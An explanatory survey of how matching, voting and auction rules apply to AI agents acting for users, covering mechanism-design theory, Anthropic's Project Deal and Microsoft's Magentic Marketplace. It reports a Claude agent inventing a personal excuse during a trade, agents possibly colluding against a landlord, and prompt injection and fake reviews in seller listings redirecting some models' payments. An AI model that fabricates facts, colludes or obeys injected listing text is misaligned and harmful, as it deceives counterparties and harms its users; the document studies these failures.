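# Matching, voting and auction rules for AI agents that act on people's behalf: what the evidence shows

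## Delegated agents and the rules they meet: the basic ideas

A delegated agent is an AI system that makes offers, reports preferences, votes or bids for a person or firm, called its user (economists say "principal"), without asking about each step. How well the user does depends partly on the agent and partly on the rules it acts under, such as the order in which a website lists offers or the way a committee counts votes. Economists have studied these rules since the 1960s. They developed their theory with people in mind, and researchers are now testing how much of it holds when language models take part.

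Suppose a nurse moving to a new city asks an AI agent to find her a flat. She tells it what she can pay, how long a commute she will accept, and that she sleeps during the day. The agent reads listings, writes to landlords, asks about noise and offers a rent. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect such agents to make searching, communicating and contracting cheaper. Because an agent's time costs almost nothing, they imagine one opening talks in January 2026 about a flat for the summer of 2027, and keeping many such talks going at once. Landlords and the forty other people who want the same flat can have agents too. Someone then has to decide who gets the flat and at what rent, based on what the agents choose to report.

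### Choosing the rules

A mechanism is a rule that turns what participants report or do into an outcome, such as a match, a winner or a price. "First to sign gets the flat" is a mechanism, and so is a sealed-bid auction for the lease. Mechanism design is the study of how to choose rules that lead self-interested participants, who know things the designer does not, to the outcome the designer wants. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) describes it as game theory in reverse, in which the analyst starts from the outcome and looks for a game that leads to it. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026) formally defines a mechanism as the set of messages each participant can send and a function from everyone's messages to an outcome. A mechanism is "direct" if participants can only report their own private information,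 such as their preferences or costs.

Social choice theory is about turning many preferences into one decision. In *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, Low and Duys mention a tenant committee deciding whether to approve a rent increase. Every household has to live with the decision, including absent households that hoped a neighbour would speak for them. Matching means pairing people with other people or with resources, such as applicants with jobs or tenants with flats, and each participant cares mainly about their own match.

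An example with two tenants and two flats shows what theorists want from a matching rule. Tom prefers the flat by the park, and Ines prefers the flat by the station. The landlord of the park flat would rather have Ines, and the landlord of the station flat would rather have Tom. All four people would rather have either match than none.

Suppose each tenant gets the flat they like best. Neither wants to move, so neither landlord can lure the other's tenant away. Economists call two participants a blocking pair if both would rather have each other than the partners the rule gave them. A stable matching has no blocking pair, and nobody in it would rather have no partner at all. Write μ(a) for a's partner and v(a, b) for the value that a puts on having b. Stability then requires, besides that last condition, that no a and b satisfy

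v(a, b) > v(a, μ(a)) and v(b, a) > v(b, μ(b)).

Giving each landlord the tenant they like best is also stable, this time because neither landlord wants to swap.

An outcome is Pareto efficient if nobody can change it to help one participant without hurting another. In symbols, x is Pareto efficient if there is no y with

u(y, tᵢ) ≥ u(x, tᵢ) for every participant i, and u(y, tᵢ) > u(x, tᵢ) for at least one,

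where tᵢ stands for i's preferences and u(y, tᵢ) for the value of y to i. Both matchings pass if tenants and landlords all count. If only the tenants count, the landlords' favourite fails, since exchanging flats would help both Tom and Ines. A claim that some market is efficient means little until one knows whose preferences went into it.

Now let the rule be to pick, among the stable matchings, the one the tenants like best. Tom and Ines have no reason to lie. The park landlord does. If she claims that she would sooner leave the flat empty than let it to Tom, the only stable matching left is the one that gives her Ines, whom she wanted all along. Her claim is a misreport: a report that differs from the preferences or costs it is supposed to represent. A mechanism is manipulable if some participant can sometimes gain by misreporting, as she can. It is strategy-proof if no participant can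 ever gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. Novikov gives the condition in one line. For true preferences t, a false report t′, the other participants' reports s and a rule F,

u(F(t, s), t) ≥ u(F(t′, s), t) for every participant and every t, t′ and s.

### The revelation principle

There are many ways to run a market besides asking people what they want, but theorists can often ignore them because of the revelation principle, a result from the 1970s. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. According to the principle, for any equilibrium of any mechanism, there is a direct mechanism, which asks people what they want, that produces the same outcomes and has honest reporting as an equilibrium.

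To see the proof, suppose tenants submit sealed bids for a lease and the winner pays their own bid. Sensible tenants bid less than the lease is worth to them. Under a new rule, tenants are asked to report their true valuations. The rule then calculates the lower bid each tenant would have made and enters it in the old auction. A tenant who lies about their valuation only replaces that bid with one they could have placed in the old auction and chose not to.

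That argument shows that honesty is one equilibrium, but it doesn't guarantee that participants will end up there. *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle* (Whitmeyer, 2026) calls the result a "principle of optimism", because a designer who relies on it in every setting has to assume that participants will play the equilibrium she likes best. In the paper's example, two participants each privately know a number that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Each reports 0 or 1, and the pair of reports is the outcome. Both get a payoff of 0 if both tell the truth or both lie, and −1 if only one lies. Both telling the truth and both lying are therefore equilibria, and the designer may care a great deal which one she gets.

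A designer can change the rules so that honesty is the only equilibrium. Whitmeyer adds a third message and sets the payoffs so that sending it is better than any lie, but honesty is better still once nobody lies. Payments can also work. If the participants' private facts are independent, each cares only about their own, and money simply adds to everyone's payoff, a designer who can charge and pay freely can get as close as she wants to the original result with honesty as the only equilibrium. Without such changes, experiments are needed to find out which equilibrium a group of language models will settle on.

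Honesty in equilibrium is also a weaker property than strategy-proofness. Honesty may be a participant's best choice only while the others are honest, and only if the participant has the right beliefs about them. Some outcomes are also impossible under any mechanism. Ghoroghi cites a 1983 theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite about a buyer and a seller who each know privately what a good is worth to them. It shows that no mechanism with honest reporting as an equilibrium can guarantee all at once that every worthwhile sale happens, that neither side loses by taking part, and that no outsider has to subsidise the deal. Voting also has an impossibility theorem.

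For most of its history, the revelation principle was used more in proofs than in designing real markets. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (Dube, 2026) explains that applying it in practice would require someone to compute the equilibrium, know the payoffs and the odds, run the rule as a trusted party, and give participants a way to state their preferences in full. Dube argues that delegation meets all these requirements: the agent has learned how to play, the platform runs the rule, and a few sentences from the user serve as the report. Delegation also puts a new party between the person and the rule.

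### Where a false report comes from

When an agent reports a person's preferences, the report can be wrong because the agent misunderstands them or because it deliberately misstates them. Suppose the nurse says she needs quiet. Her agent might take this to mean a street without traffic and rank a flat below a family with small children first. Or it might understand that she would pay up to 1,400 a month but tell the landlord that her limit is 1,200. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) gives a similar example of deliberate misstatement, in which someone willing to give ten oranges for an apple understates that preference in order to give only five.

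Theory written for humans covers only lying, because economists assumed that participants know what they want and worried about whether they would say so truthfully. A strategy-proof rule removes any reason to lie, but it doesn't help a family whose agent got its ranking wrong, because the rule processes a wrong ranking exactly as it would a correct one.

Shahidi and colleagues give two reasons why agents misunderstand users: users cannot spell out everything they care about, and agents misread or wrongly fill in what users do say. The researchers expect misunderstanding to grow with the number of things that matter to the user. For example, someone selling a home mostly weighs price against speed, while a buyer may care about commute, schools, safety, layout, age and resale value.

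*An Economy of AI Agents*, a companion chapter by Hadfield and Koh (2025), describes a model by the economist Annie Liang in which AI "clones" search an unlimited population for the best match for the people they represent. When enough traits matter, even small errors in the clones make the result worse than meeting just two people in person. Such errors can also distort prices. Prices still reflect what people want if every buyer is too small to move the market and the agents' mistakes are independent and average out to zero. I doubt that mistakes would be independent in a market where thousands of users rely on copies of one model.

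Users can sometimes gain by lying to their own agents. Dube proves that the most a user can gain this way is the difference in value, to the user, between what the agent does when given an honest description and the best action another description could have led it to take. If the agent already takes the best action within its reach, which Dube calls being loyal, honesty is optimal.

To measure the gap, Dube tested 25 production models from five providers, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and models of the GPT-5 series. Each model bid for a client in an auction where the winner pays their own bid. The rival's bid was equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 300, which makes half the client's value the best bid, and 17 of the models bid exactly half. Dube then applied a cap that the models did not know about, which counted the part of any bid above 40 at only 40 percent. A client who valued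 the item at 200 and said so got a bid of 64 instead of 100. She had to claim a value of 380 to get a bid of 100. Clients did better by exaggerating with every model. Because Dube imposed the cap from outside, the experiment is not evidence about the models' own safety training, but it does show that an external restriction on a competent agent can be enough to make clients do worse by being honest with it.

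### Honest reports and joint gains

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) defines the field of cooperative AI as AI research that tries to help individuals, both humans and machines, find ways to improve their joint welfare. It groups the abilities this takes under understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. One of its examples of commitment is a driver in heavy traffic who would make room for another driver to cross several lanes if she could be sure the other driver would keep moving and not stay in her lane.

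Honest participants can still miss such gains. Suppose two agents each choose between hunting a stag, which takes both of them, and catching a hare alone. A stag is worth 4 to each, a hare 3, and a failed stag hunt nothing. An agent that expects the other to go for the hare does best to do the same, so the pair can end up with a total of 6 when 8 was available. Dube uses these payoffs to show that a restriction on agents can look harmless when one checks each agent separately but still remove the better result for both.

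Language models run into problems of this kind. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde reports on six models that played games in which each player does better by defecting, although all would do better if everyone cooperated. With no mechanism to help them, the models averaged 0.072 on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates). Only GPT-4o sometimes cooperated.

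Agents that are loyal to their users can still leave those users worse off. A person often gains by bargaining through an agent that is less eager to settle than they are, and Hadfield and Koh point out that users can set an AI agent's eagerness almost at will. If everyone sends a stubborn agent, they miss deals that would have helped both sides.

Strategy-proofness means that nobody gains by lying alone, but participants may still gain by colluding. Suppose the highest bidder gets a lease and pays the second-highest bid, so no single bidder can profit from a misreport. Three tenants value the flat at 1,500, 1,400 and 1,000 a month. If all three bid honestly, the first tenant gets it for 1,400. If her agent persuades the second tenant's agent to bid 900, she pays 1,000, and the two tenants can split a saving of 400 a month at the landlord's expense. Simpler software has already produced similar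 results without any explicit agreement. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which independent pricing algorithms settled on prices above the competitive level, and evidence from German petrol stations after algorithmic pricing arrived there in 2017. Collusion is successful cooperation from the agents' side, which is why Tewolde wants evaluations to record who benefits and at whose expense.

Researchers can test any rule that delegated agents use in two ways. The first test is whether the users gained jointly. This is measured by welfare, the total benefit to users from the outcome, and the answer depends on whom one counts and on what would have happened otherwise. The second test is whether any one user could have gained by misreporting. To find out, a researcher changes one participant's report, holds the others fixed and compares what that participant gets. A rule can pass either test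 and fail the other. For example, a landlord who chooses a tenant by drawing names from a hat gives applicants no reason to lie, but he also ignores everything they could have told him. A rule that can be manipulated may still serve everyone well as long as nobody exploits it.

### What cheap agents might change

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase argued that the costs of using markets do much to explain why firms exist and how large they grow. These costs come from finding out prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that the other side keeps to them. The "Coasean singularity" is the speculation that AI agents could make most of this work almost free.

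In the boldest part of their forecast, Shahidi and colleagues suggest that agents could make it practical to use mechanisms that economists admire but few markets have adopted. Deferred acceptance, for example, produces stable matchings and is strategy-proof for the proposing side, the side that applies. But it requires comprehensive rankings, and hardly anyone could rank a thousand flats. Platforms such as Upwork and Tinder rely on recommendations instead. An agent could write the ranking from a paragraph of description. It might even infer tastes the user had never put into words, as when a buyer keeps returning to houses with large windows near parks. Agents could also ask questions that users would find awkward to ask themselves. If both sides commit their agents in advance to raise every legally permitted topic, a question about maternity leave doesn't reveal that a job applicant is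 interested in it.

It is unclear how much of this forecast will come true, and Shahidi and colleagues leave the net effect on welfare to future evidence. For the claim that agents can produce rankings good enough for a matching rule, they cite a working paper by three of their five authors. They also expect losses from congestion, which occurs when recipients get more requests than they can answer or compare. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey of market designs from trading floors to blockchains, is less optimistic. It concludes that impossibility theorems return in new forms as technology changes, and that designers can choose only where the loss falls and whether anyone can see it. For AI agents, the survey identifies the binding limit as the number of dimensions on which they can report, whereas the forecast treats reporting as the step about to become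 easy.

Hadfield and Koh are warier about the agents themselves. Developers build them to optimise, but nobody can be sure what they actually optimise, so economists cannot simply replace the consumer in their models with an AI agent. Markets also rely on institutions made for people. A landlord can sue a tenant, for example, because the tenant has a legally recognised identity. When Hadfield and Koh wrote, AI agents had no comparable system of registration, and it was unclear how far users should be held responsible for their agents' unforeseeable actions.

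Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that users bring along from "bowling-shoe" agents, which the platform supplies to its visitors. The nurse's own agent carries her instructions from one rental site to the next and can compare them all, though a site may slow it down or block it. The site's agent takes no effort to set up and has access to data that outsiders lack, but it may steer her towards the listings the site wants to fill and never mention a competitor's. Its loyalty matters in practice because an agent that answers to the site can use whatever she tells it, and a nurse who reveals the most she would pay may well end up paying that much.

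## Project Deal: Claude agents trading for 69 people without an allocation rule

For one week in December 2025, 69 people in a San Francisco office let AI agents buy and sell their belongings for them. They all worked for Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and every agent ran on Claude. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) compares the market to Craigslist, the classified-advertising site, except that the agents did all the dealing. An item went to whichever agent closed a deal with the seller's agent, as there was no rule for who should get what.

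Each participant first talked to Claude for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Sellers gave a minimum price as well as an asking price. The answers went into a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before it starts work. One participant, Rowan, wanted his agent to talk like "an exasperated cowboy down on his luck", and it did all week. Everyone had $100 to spend. At the end, Anthropic gave each person a gift card for that amount, plus what they had earned and minus what they had spent.

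The agents traded in a channel on Slack, the company's chat platform. They took turns in random order, and on its turn an agent could list an item, make an offer for someone else's or close a deal. Because the order was random, no agent was always first to an item. Always being first would matter if agents tend to take the first offer they see. The agents wrote in ordinary language and could not go back to their users for approval. Afterwards, people brought in the goods and handed them over at the agreed prices.

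The agents closed 186 deals across more than 500 listed items, for a total of just over $4,000. Most participants said they would do it again, and 46 percent said they would pay for such a service.

### Four copies of the market

Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, with the same people and belongings. In Runs A and D, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In Runs B and C, each participant had an equal chance of getting Opus 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants could watch Runs A and B on Slack, but they did not know how the two differed or which one would count.

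Participants carried out only the deals from Run A, which had no Haiku agents. All the evidence about weaker agents therefore comes from deals that nobody carried out, and no participant lost real money to a stronger model.

The random assignment makes the comparison between models credible. Someone selling a good bicycle will do better than someone selling an old jigsaw, whichever model represents them. Because the same people and items appeared in every run, with models assigned by chance, Anthropic could compare how each person or item did under different models.

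### The value of a stronger agent

In the mixed runs, people completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. That is a large difference, since the average participant made between five and six deals per run, counting both purchases and sales. An item was also about seven percentage points more likely to sell if an Opus agent offered it. If the model made no difference, a gap in sale rates at least that large would occur by chance about 6 percent of the time, slightly above the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance.

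To estimate the effect on prices, Anthropic fitted a regression to all 782 completed sales in the four runs:

price = item + run + 2.68 × (seller has Opus) − 2.45 × (buyer has Opus) + error.

The "item" term controls for price differences between items, and the "run" term controls for differences between the four markets. After these adjustments, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, compared with a median price of $12. For someone with about three sales and three purchases, having Haiku instead of Opus would have cost around $15.

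The gap is bigger in the raw averages, but those also compare different items. Opus sellers got $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, a difference of $5.55. The regression estimate of the effect of the buyer's model is less than half of that.

In the most striking case, the same person sold a broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. In the $65 sale, the seller's agent asked for $75, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they split the difference. The opening price can matter a lot. When Opus was selling a lab-grown ruby, it asked for $60 and several interested agents bid the price up to $65, whereas Haiku asked for $40 and came down to $35.

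The experiment randomized which model each person had, but not who traded with whom. Anthropic warns that the price estimates may be too high if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities. This matters for research on haggling skill, though a user would presumably be glad to have an agent that was good at either haggling or finding opportunities.

Most of the price advantage depends on the other side having a weaker agent. If both sides switch from Haiku to Opus, the two effects in the regression nearly cancel and the price rises by only 23 cents, though there was no all-Haiku market to check this against. The extra deals are harder to interpret. Some may have come at the expense of other users, because a Haiku agent can't buy the ruby once an Opus agent has bought it.

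### Whether users noticed

Participants saw their results from all four runs and filled in a survey before anyone learned which run was real. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Satisfaction was slightly higher with Opus, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other. Of these, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher.

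Participants in this survey could see all four sets of results and lacked only the names of the models, so they had a better chance of spotting a weak agent than an ordinary user would. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, argues that people could see the deal they got but not the one they might have got. That would be true of users in a real market, but it was not true of these participants.

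Even so, the survey is weak evidence that people cannot tell the difference. With 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer the same model before a standard test could rule out chance, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate preference for Opus. Deals that were unfair in opposite directions can also average out to a fairness score near 4. The 11 people who preferred their Haiku results were not necessarily mistaken, because they were ranking whole bundles of goods, and someone who got a book they wanted may not care that another agent would have saved them $3. The survey does suggest that losses of this size are too small to show up clearly in people's satisfaction.

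### Instructions to bargain hard

Hadfield and Koh expected users to choose almost freely how readily their agents would settle, and some participants tried to do so. One told Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first", while another wanted his colleagues to think of him as nice and "not a haggler".

Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and pick out the participants who had asked for aggressive bargaining. Their items were not significantly more likely to sell. The items that did sell went for about $6 more, but these sellers had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After adjusting for asking price, the difference was about $1 and not significant. Buyers who had asked for aggressive bargaining paid 56 cents more than others, a difference that was also well within what chance could produce.

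Anthropic concludes that the model mattered much more than the instructions, but the experiment gives better evidence that the model mattered than that the instructions mattered little. Anthropic assigned the models at random, while participants chose their own instructions, and people who ask for a tough agent may differ in other ways. The estimates are also imprecise. For buyers, the data are compatible with tough instructions leading them to pay anything from about $3 less to over $4 more, a range that includes the entire $2.45 benefit of having Opus as a buyer. Anthropic also cites a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra in which people's prompting strategies affected how their agents performed.

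### Revealed limits and invented facts

Rowan's agent advertised for a bicycle and said it had "up to $100" to spend, which was his entire budget. A human buyer would usually keep that quiet. When the haggling started, the agent pleaded that it didn't have much money. The seller's agent did not hold out for more than $65, but a tougher one might have.

Another agent offered a free day out with its user's dog. In the long exchange that followed, one of the agents apologised for a slow reply and blamed it on a move into a new flat, which it had made up. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person chatting online. The day out still took place, but an agent that invents facts about itself could also invent facts about the goods it sells, such as the condition of a bicycle's brakes. Anthropic treats the episode as a warning against running such a market without more safeguards.

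It is not obvious how hard an honest agent should push. Anthropic has been asking law firms how lawyers press a client's case while still respecting the other side, according to *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026), a Swedish article based on Financial Times reporting.

### Total gains

None of the price results show whether the market was efficient. Suppose a seller would part with a lamp for c dollars or more, and a buyer would pay up to v. If they trade at price p, the seller gains p − c and the buyer gains v − p. Together they gain

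(p − c) + (v − p) = v − c,

whatever the price. A better bargainer gets a bigger share of v − c without making it any bigger. Welfare depends on which items change hands and who ends up with them.

To judge that, a researcher would need to know what each of the 69 people would pay for each of the 500-odd items, and then find the best possible set of trades. Anthropic did not compute that set. Most of the listed items went unsold in Run A. Some may have been missed opportunities, and others may have been things nobody wanted. Not every closed deal was a success either, since one agent bought its user a duplicate of the snowboard he already owned. A central matching rule could have compared every possible trade at once, but it would have needed the same missing information about what people would pay.

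The setting was also friendly. The participants were volunteers spending money their employer had given them, they would have to face their colleagues when they handed over the goods, and nobody had set out to cheat. *BazaarBench* (2026) later simulated a second-hand market in which, as on many real sites, sellers state the quality of each item and the agents rate one another after a deal.

Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, supply the missing benchmark by making up the preferences themselves. They give each agent a numerical value for every good, so they can calculate the largest total gain available, S*, and score a result with total gain S as

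W = (S − S₀) / (S* − S₀),

where S₀ is the total with no trade. In one of their games, two agents hold different stocks of two goods and have up to eight messages to agree on an exchange. The researchers ran 90 such markets for each of ten models and varied what each agent knew about the other's preferences.

When agents knew only which good the other side preferred, GPT-6 Sol achieved 97.7 percent of the possible gains and Claude Sonnet 5 achieved 72.1 percent. When they also knew exactly how much the other side valued each good, GPT-6 Sol fell to 90.8 percent and Claude Sonnet 5 rose to 85.6 percent. One set of conversations between two Sonnet 5 agents shows how extra information can reduce the total gain. Knowing only the preferred good, they swapped two units for two, the best trade available. With exact values, the first agent got two units for one, which was better for that agent but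 reduced the total gain to 75 percent of the maximum.

These results are relevant to the agent that announced its $100 limit. In another game, a buyer and a seller bargained over a single good, and Erdogan and colleagues scored each result from 0 for no deal to 1 for an even split. In games of up to six messages, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 both scored 0.71 when the agents knew only whether a worthwhile deal existed. When both agents were told the buyer's value and the seller's cost, GPT-6 Sol's score rose to 0.83 and Grok 4.7's fell to 0.17.

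Total gains can also fall. In a sealed-bid market with three buyers and three sellers, agents that knew everyone's exact values demanded better prices, and sellers often asked for more than buyers had offered. The share of possible gains that Claude Opus 5.5 agents achieved fell from 94.6 percent to 64.1 percent. In all these comparisons, each model traded with copies of itself, so the results don't show what happens when one side has a stronger agent.

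### Unequal agents since Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) was a more controlled follow-up, again with Claude agents. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about their reading, and had an agent trade for a book they would enjoy. They also ranked ten books themselves. The agents' rankings agreed with their users' on 61 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented.

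Anthropic then re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. An agent's model again affected how it fared more than its instructions did. Because the researchers varied the instructions this time, the result answers the main objection to the earlier finding.

Other tests also find large differences between models. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), agents run a simulated business for a year and bargain with suppliers. Claude Opus 4.7 kept 0.811 of the bargaining range and Kimi K2.6 kept 0.596, compared with 0.50 for a model that always accepted the first quote. Almost every honest negotiation ended in a deal, so the models differed mainly in the prices they got.

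Bargaining skill depends on more than model size. *Learning to Sell* (2026) trained a fairly small model, Qwen3-30B, to sell three items to three buyers within seven messages. Training raised the model's share of the available surplus from 0.189 to 0.343, compared with 0.195 for GPT-5.4. The model closed deals about as often as before, but it more often sold to the buyer who valued the item most, which can increase the total gain as well as the seller's share.

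Users can't count on the most expensive model to perform best, either. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), where each model runs a coffee roaster in a simulated market, Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned the most, $15,900, followed by GPT-6 Astra with $14,400. Claude Opus 5.5, from the tier above Sonnet, sold about as much coffee at less than half the margin and earned roughly a third as much as GPT-6 Astra.

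## Magentic Marketplace: how search results and the order of offers steer agents

The agents in Project Deal took turns in random order. Two months earlier, in October 2025, Microsoft had released *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a simulated market in which a business could win customers simply by making the first offer. The market has up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, each with a language model as its agent. Assistant agents shop for customers, and service agents sell for businesses. One version of the market has Mexican restaurants and another has home-improvement contractors.

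The researchers made up all the preferences and prices, so they could work out the best possible set of purchases and compare the agents' results with it.

### One restaurant order

One of the invented customers, Alice Babel, wants a plate of crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. Agents in the market can take five actions: search, send a message, propose an order, pay, and fetch new messages. Alice's assistant agent searches first, and the platform returns the names of some restaurants with a short description of each. The descriptions leave a lot out, so the assistant writes to a few restaurants to ask what they charge for flautas and whether they have live music.

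Each service agent knows its own restaurant's menu and amenities but not Alice's budget. It makes an offer by sending a proposal that lists dishes, quantities and prices. The assistant fetches its messages, chooses a proposal and pays by giving that proposal's number. It can pay as soon as one proposal has arrived, without waiting for the others.

If customer i accepts proposal j, the customer's gain is

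Uᵢⱼ = Vᵢ × Fᵢⱼ − Pⱼ,

where V is the value of having the whole request met, P is the price, and F is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if anything is missing. Bansal and colleagues set V at twice the average price of the dishes requested. If flautas cost $11 on average, V is 22. A restaurant that has everything Alice asked for and charges $10 leaves her 12 better off. One that charges $9 but has no live music leaves her 9 worse off, as if she had paid for nothing.

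Welfare is the sum of these gains over all completed purchases. It counts only customers' gains, so a discount raises welfare even though the restaurant loses the same amount. A purchase that doesn't meet the request is a more serious failure, because the customer loses the value of a suitable meal and nobody else gains it.

### Ideal and realistic search

The researchers compared the agents with four simple ways of choosing among restaurants that serve the right dishes:

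- pick one at random;
- pick the cheapest, ignoring amenities;
- pick at random among those that also have the right amenities;
- pick the cheapest of those that have the right amenities, which is the optimum.

Under ideal search, the platform gave each assistant the three best matches for its customer. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the optimum, and Microsoft's November 2025 *Magentic Marketplace* post reports the same for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These models did better than picking at random among restaurants that met every requirement. All of those restaurants would have satisfied the customer, so the agents can only have done better by paying less.

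Realistic search was harder. Assistants had to write their own queries, and the platform returned pages of ten businesses based on their menus. The proprietary models still beat the two baselines that ignored amenities, and GPT-5 stayed near the optimum. The open models varied more. OpenAI's fairly small GPT-OSS-20b did better than GPT-4o in the restaurant market under both kinds of search. Qwen3-4B was competitive under ideal search but did much worse when the results included irrelevant businesses. Qwen3-14B did badly under both, sometimes stopping before it paid and sometimes buying far too much.

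### Longer lists and worse purchases

Welfare fell for every model when Bansal and colleagues increased the number of search results from 3 to 100, even though an agent can read a hundred listings in the time a person takes to read three. The table gives Microsoft's rounded welfare totals for the market with 100 customers, where the optimum was about 2,200.

| Model | Welfare with 3 results | Welfare with 100 results |
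|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,000 | about 1,100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,850 | 1,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,800 | 600 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,700 | 1,350 |
| GPT-4o | 1,550 | 1,450 |

The text of Microsoft's post gives GPT-5's final value as 1,400, but the post's chart and the 44 percent fall reported in the paper both suggest about 1,100. The experiment ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so the result may understate what the model could do.

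A perfect shopper would never do worse with a longer list of businesses, because it could ignore the extra ones. These agents went wrong in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4 contacted few businesses however many it saw, and often chose ones that did not sell what the customer wanted. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, over a hundred per customer, and its results still got worse as the list grew.

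Bansal and colleagues suggest that long lists lead agents into more conversations with unsuitable businesses. These conversations fill up the text the model has to keep track of, and they make it more likely that an early proposal is a bad one. The welfare formula shows how costly that can be. Suppose an agent pays the average price p for an order that has a probability q of meeting the whole request. Since V is 2p, the customer's expected gain is

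q × 2p − p = (2q − 1)p.

If the order is more likely than not to lack something, the customer would be better off buying nothing. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by making agents wait for more proposals and checking whether the decline disappeared.

### Taking the first proposal

Magentic Marketplace tested the effect of ranking by changing only the order of three identical businesses in the search results. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the business in each position about equally often. Qwen3-4B chose the business listed third in 57 percent of restaurant searches and 67 percent of contractor searches.

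The order in which proposals arrived mattered far more. The researchers recorded whether each assistant accepted the first, second or third proposal it received. In Microsoft's chart, GPT-4o and Qwen3-4B accepted the first every time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 93 percent of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 87 percent and GPT-OSS-20b 80 percent. Among models that completed purchases, the lowest rate was 60 percent, for GPT-4.1 with contractors, where the first proposal was still accepted 4.5 times as often as the third. Bansal and colleagues report a general advantage of 10 to 30 times for replying first.

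That ratio is rough. All the percentages in the chart are multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests about 15 purchases per model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would then have accepted the first proposal 14 times and the third once, and one more purchase from the third business would have roughly halved its ratio. The preference itself is unlikely to be due to chance. If an agent were equally likely to take any of three proposals, the probability of it taking the first at least 14 times out of 15 would be about two in a million.

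The researchers describe the result as an advantage for speed over quality. They measured how often early proposals won, so a business can't tell from the result how much cheaper a late offer would have to be to win. The result is still worrying because the assistants had instructions to find the lowest price that met every requirement, and an agent that pays before the second proposal arrives cannot know whether it has done so.

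### Speed and ranking as an allocation rule

Suppose two restaurants can both give Alice everything she wants. One replies after two seconds and charges $12, and the other replies after five seconds and charges $10. If her agent pays for the first proposal it gets, the cheaper restaurant loses the order. Cutting its price further wouldn't help, but a faster system could win it the order.

Customers' agents in Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace usually accept the first offer they receive, although no rule requires this and customers want the offer that benefits them most. A platform that sold faster message delivery would therefore in effect be selling orders, and businesses would have reason to send a proposal before checking that it meets the request. Search ranking also matters when an agent contacts only a few of the businesses it sees, because the others never get to make an offer.

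*A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) estimates how much being listed first is worth in money. The researchers showed models two closely matched products and raised the price of one until the model chose it only half the time. Among models that responded strongly to price, being listed first was worth at most 3.2 percent of the price. It was worth 14 percent for GPT-4o mini, and more than 80 percent for Amazon's Nova Micro and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which responded only weakly to price. Nobody seems to have published a similar estimate for reply speed, though a business choosing between a discount and a faster system would need one.

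### What sellers can get away with

Sellers can also try to influence agents through what they write. Bansal and colleagues put manipulative text in some businesses' descriptions, including fake awards, fake reviews and frightening claims about competitors. They also tried prompt injection, which is text disguised as an instruction to the model.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by the manipulation. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted it, though the more aggressive prompt injection diverted some of Gemini's purchases away from honest restaurants. With GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4B, prompt injection could send every payment to the manipulative business. Fake awards and popularity claims also worked on GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4B. In a market with many different agents, a dishonest seller can therefore make money without fooling the strongest model.

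Sellers may not need to lie either. Buecheler and colleagues added single sentences to product descriptions, told the models nothing to suggest that they were false, and measured how large a price increase each one could offset. If S(g) is the share of choices won by a product that costs a fraction g more than its rival, the value of the sentence is the smallest g at which

S(g) ≤ ½.

For GPT-4o, a claim that headphones were a bestseller with over 10,000 buyers was worth 12.9 percent of the price, or about $17 on a $130 pair. A recommendation from audio experts was worth 19.8 percent. For the Claude Sonnet model in the study, each was worth less than 2 percent.

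How often a sentence wins can be a misleading measure of its influence. When prices were equal, GPT-4o chose a product 95 percent of the time if it was described as almost sold out, but a price difference of 1.6 percent was enough to cancel the effect. The effect of a recommendation also depended on whether it made sense for the product. Audio experts' approval of a coffee machine was worth only 1.9 percent of the price.

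These sentences contain information, so an agent that responds to them is not necessarily making a mistake. A product with many buyers, for example, may well be better. But sellers know that an agent often cannot check their claims.

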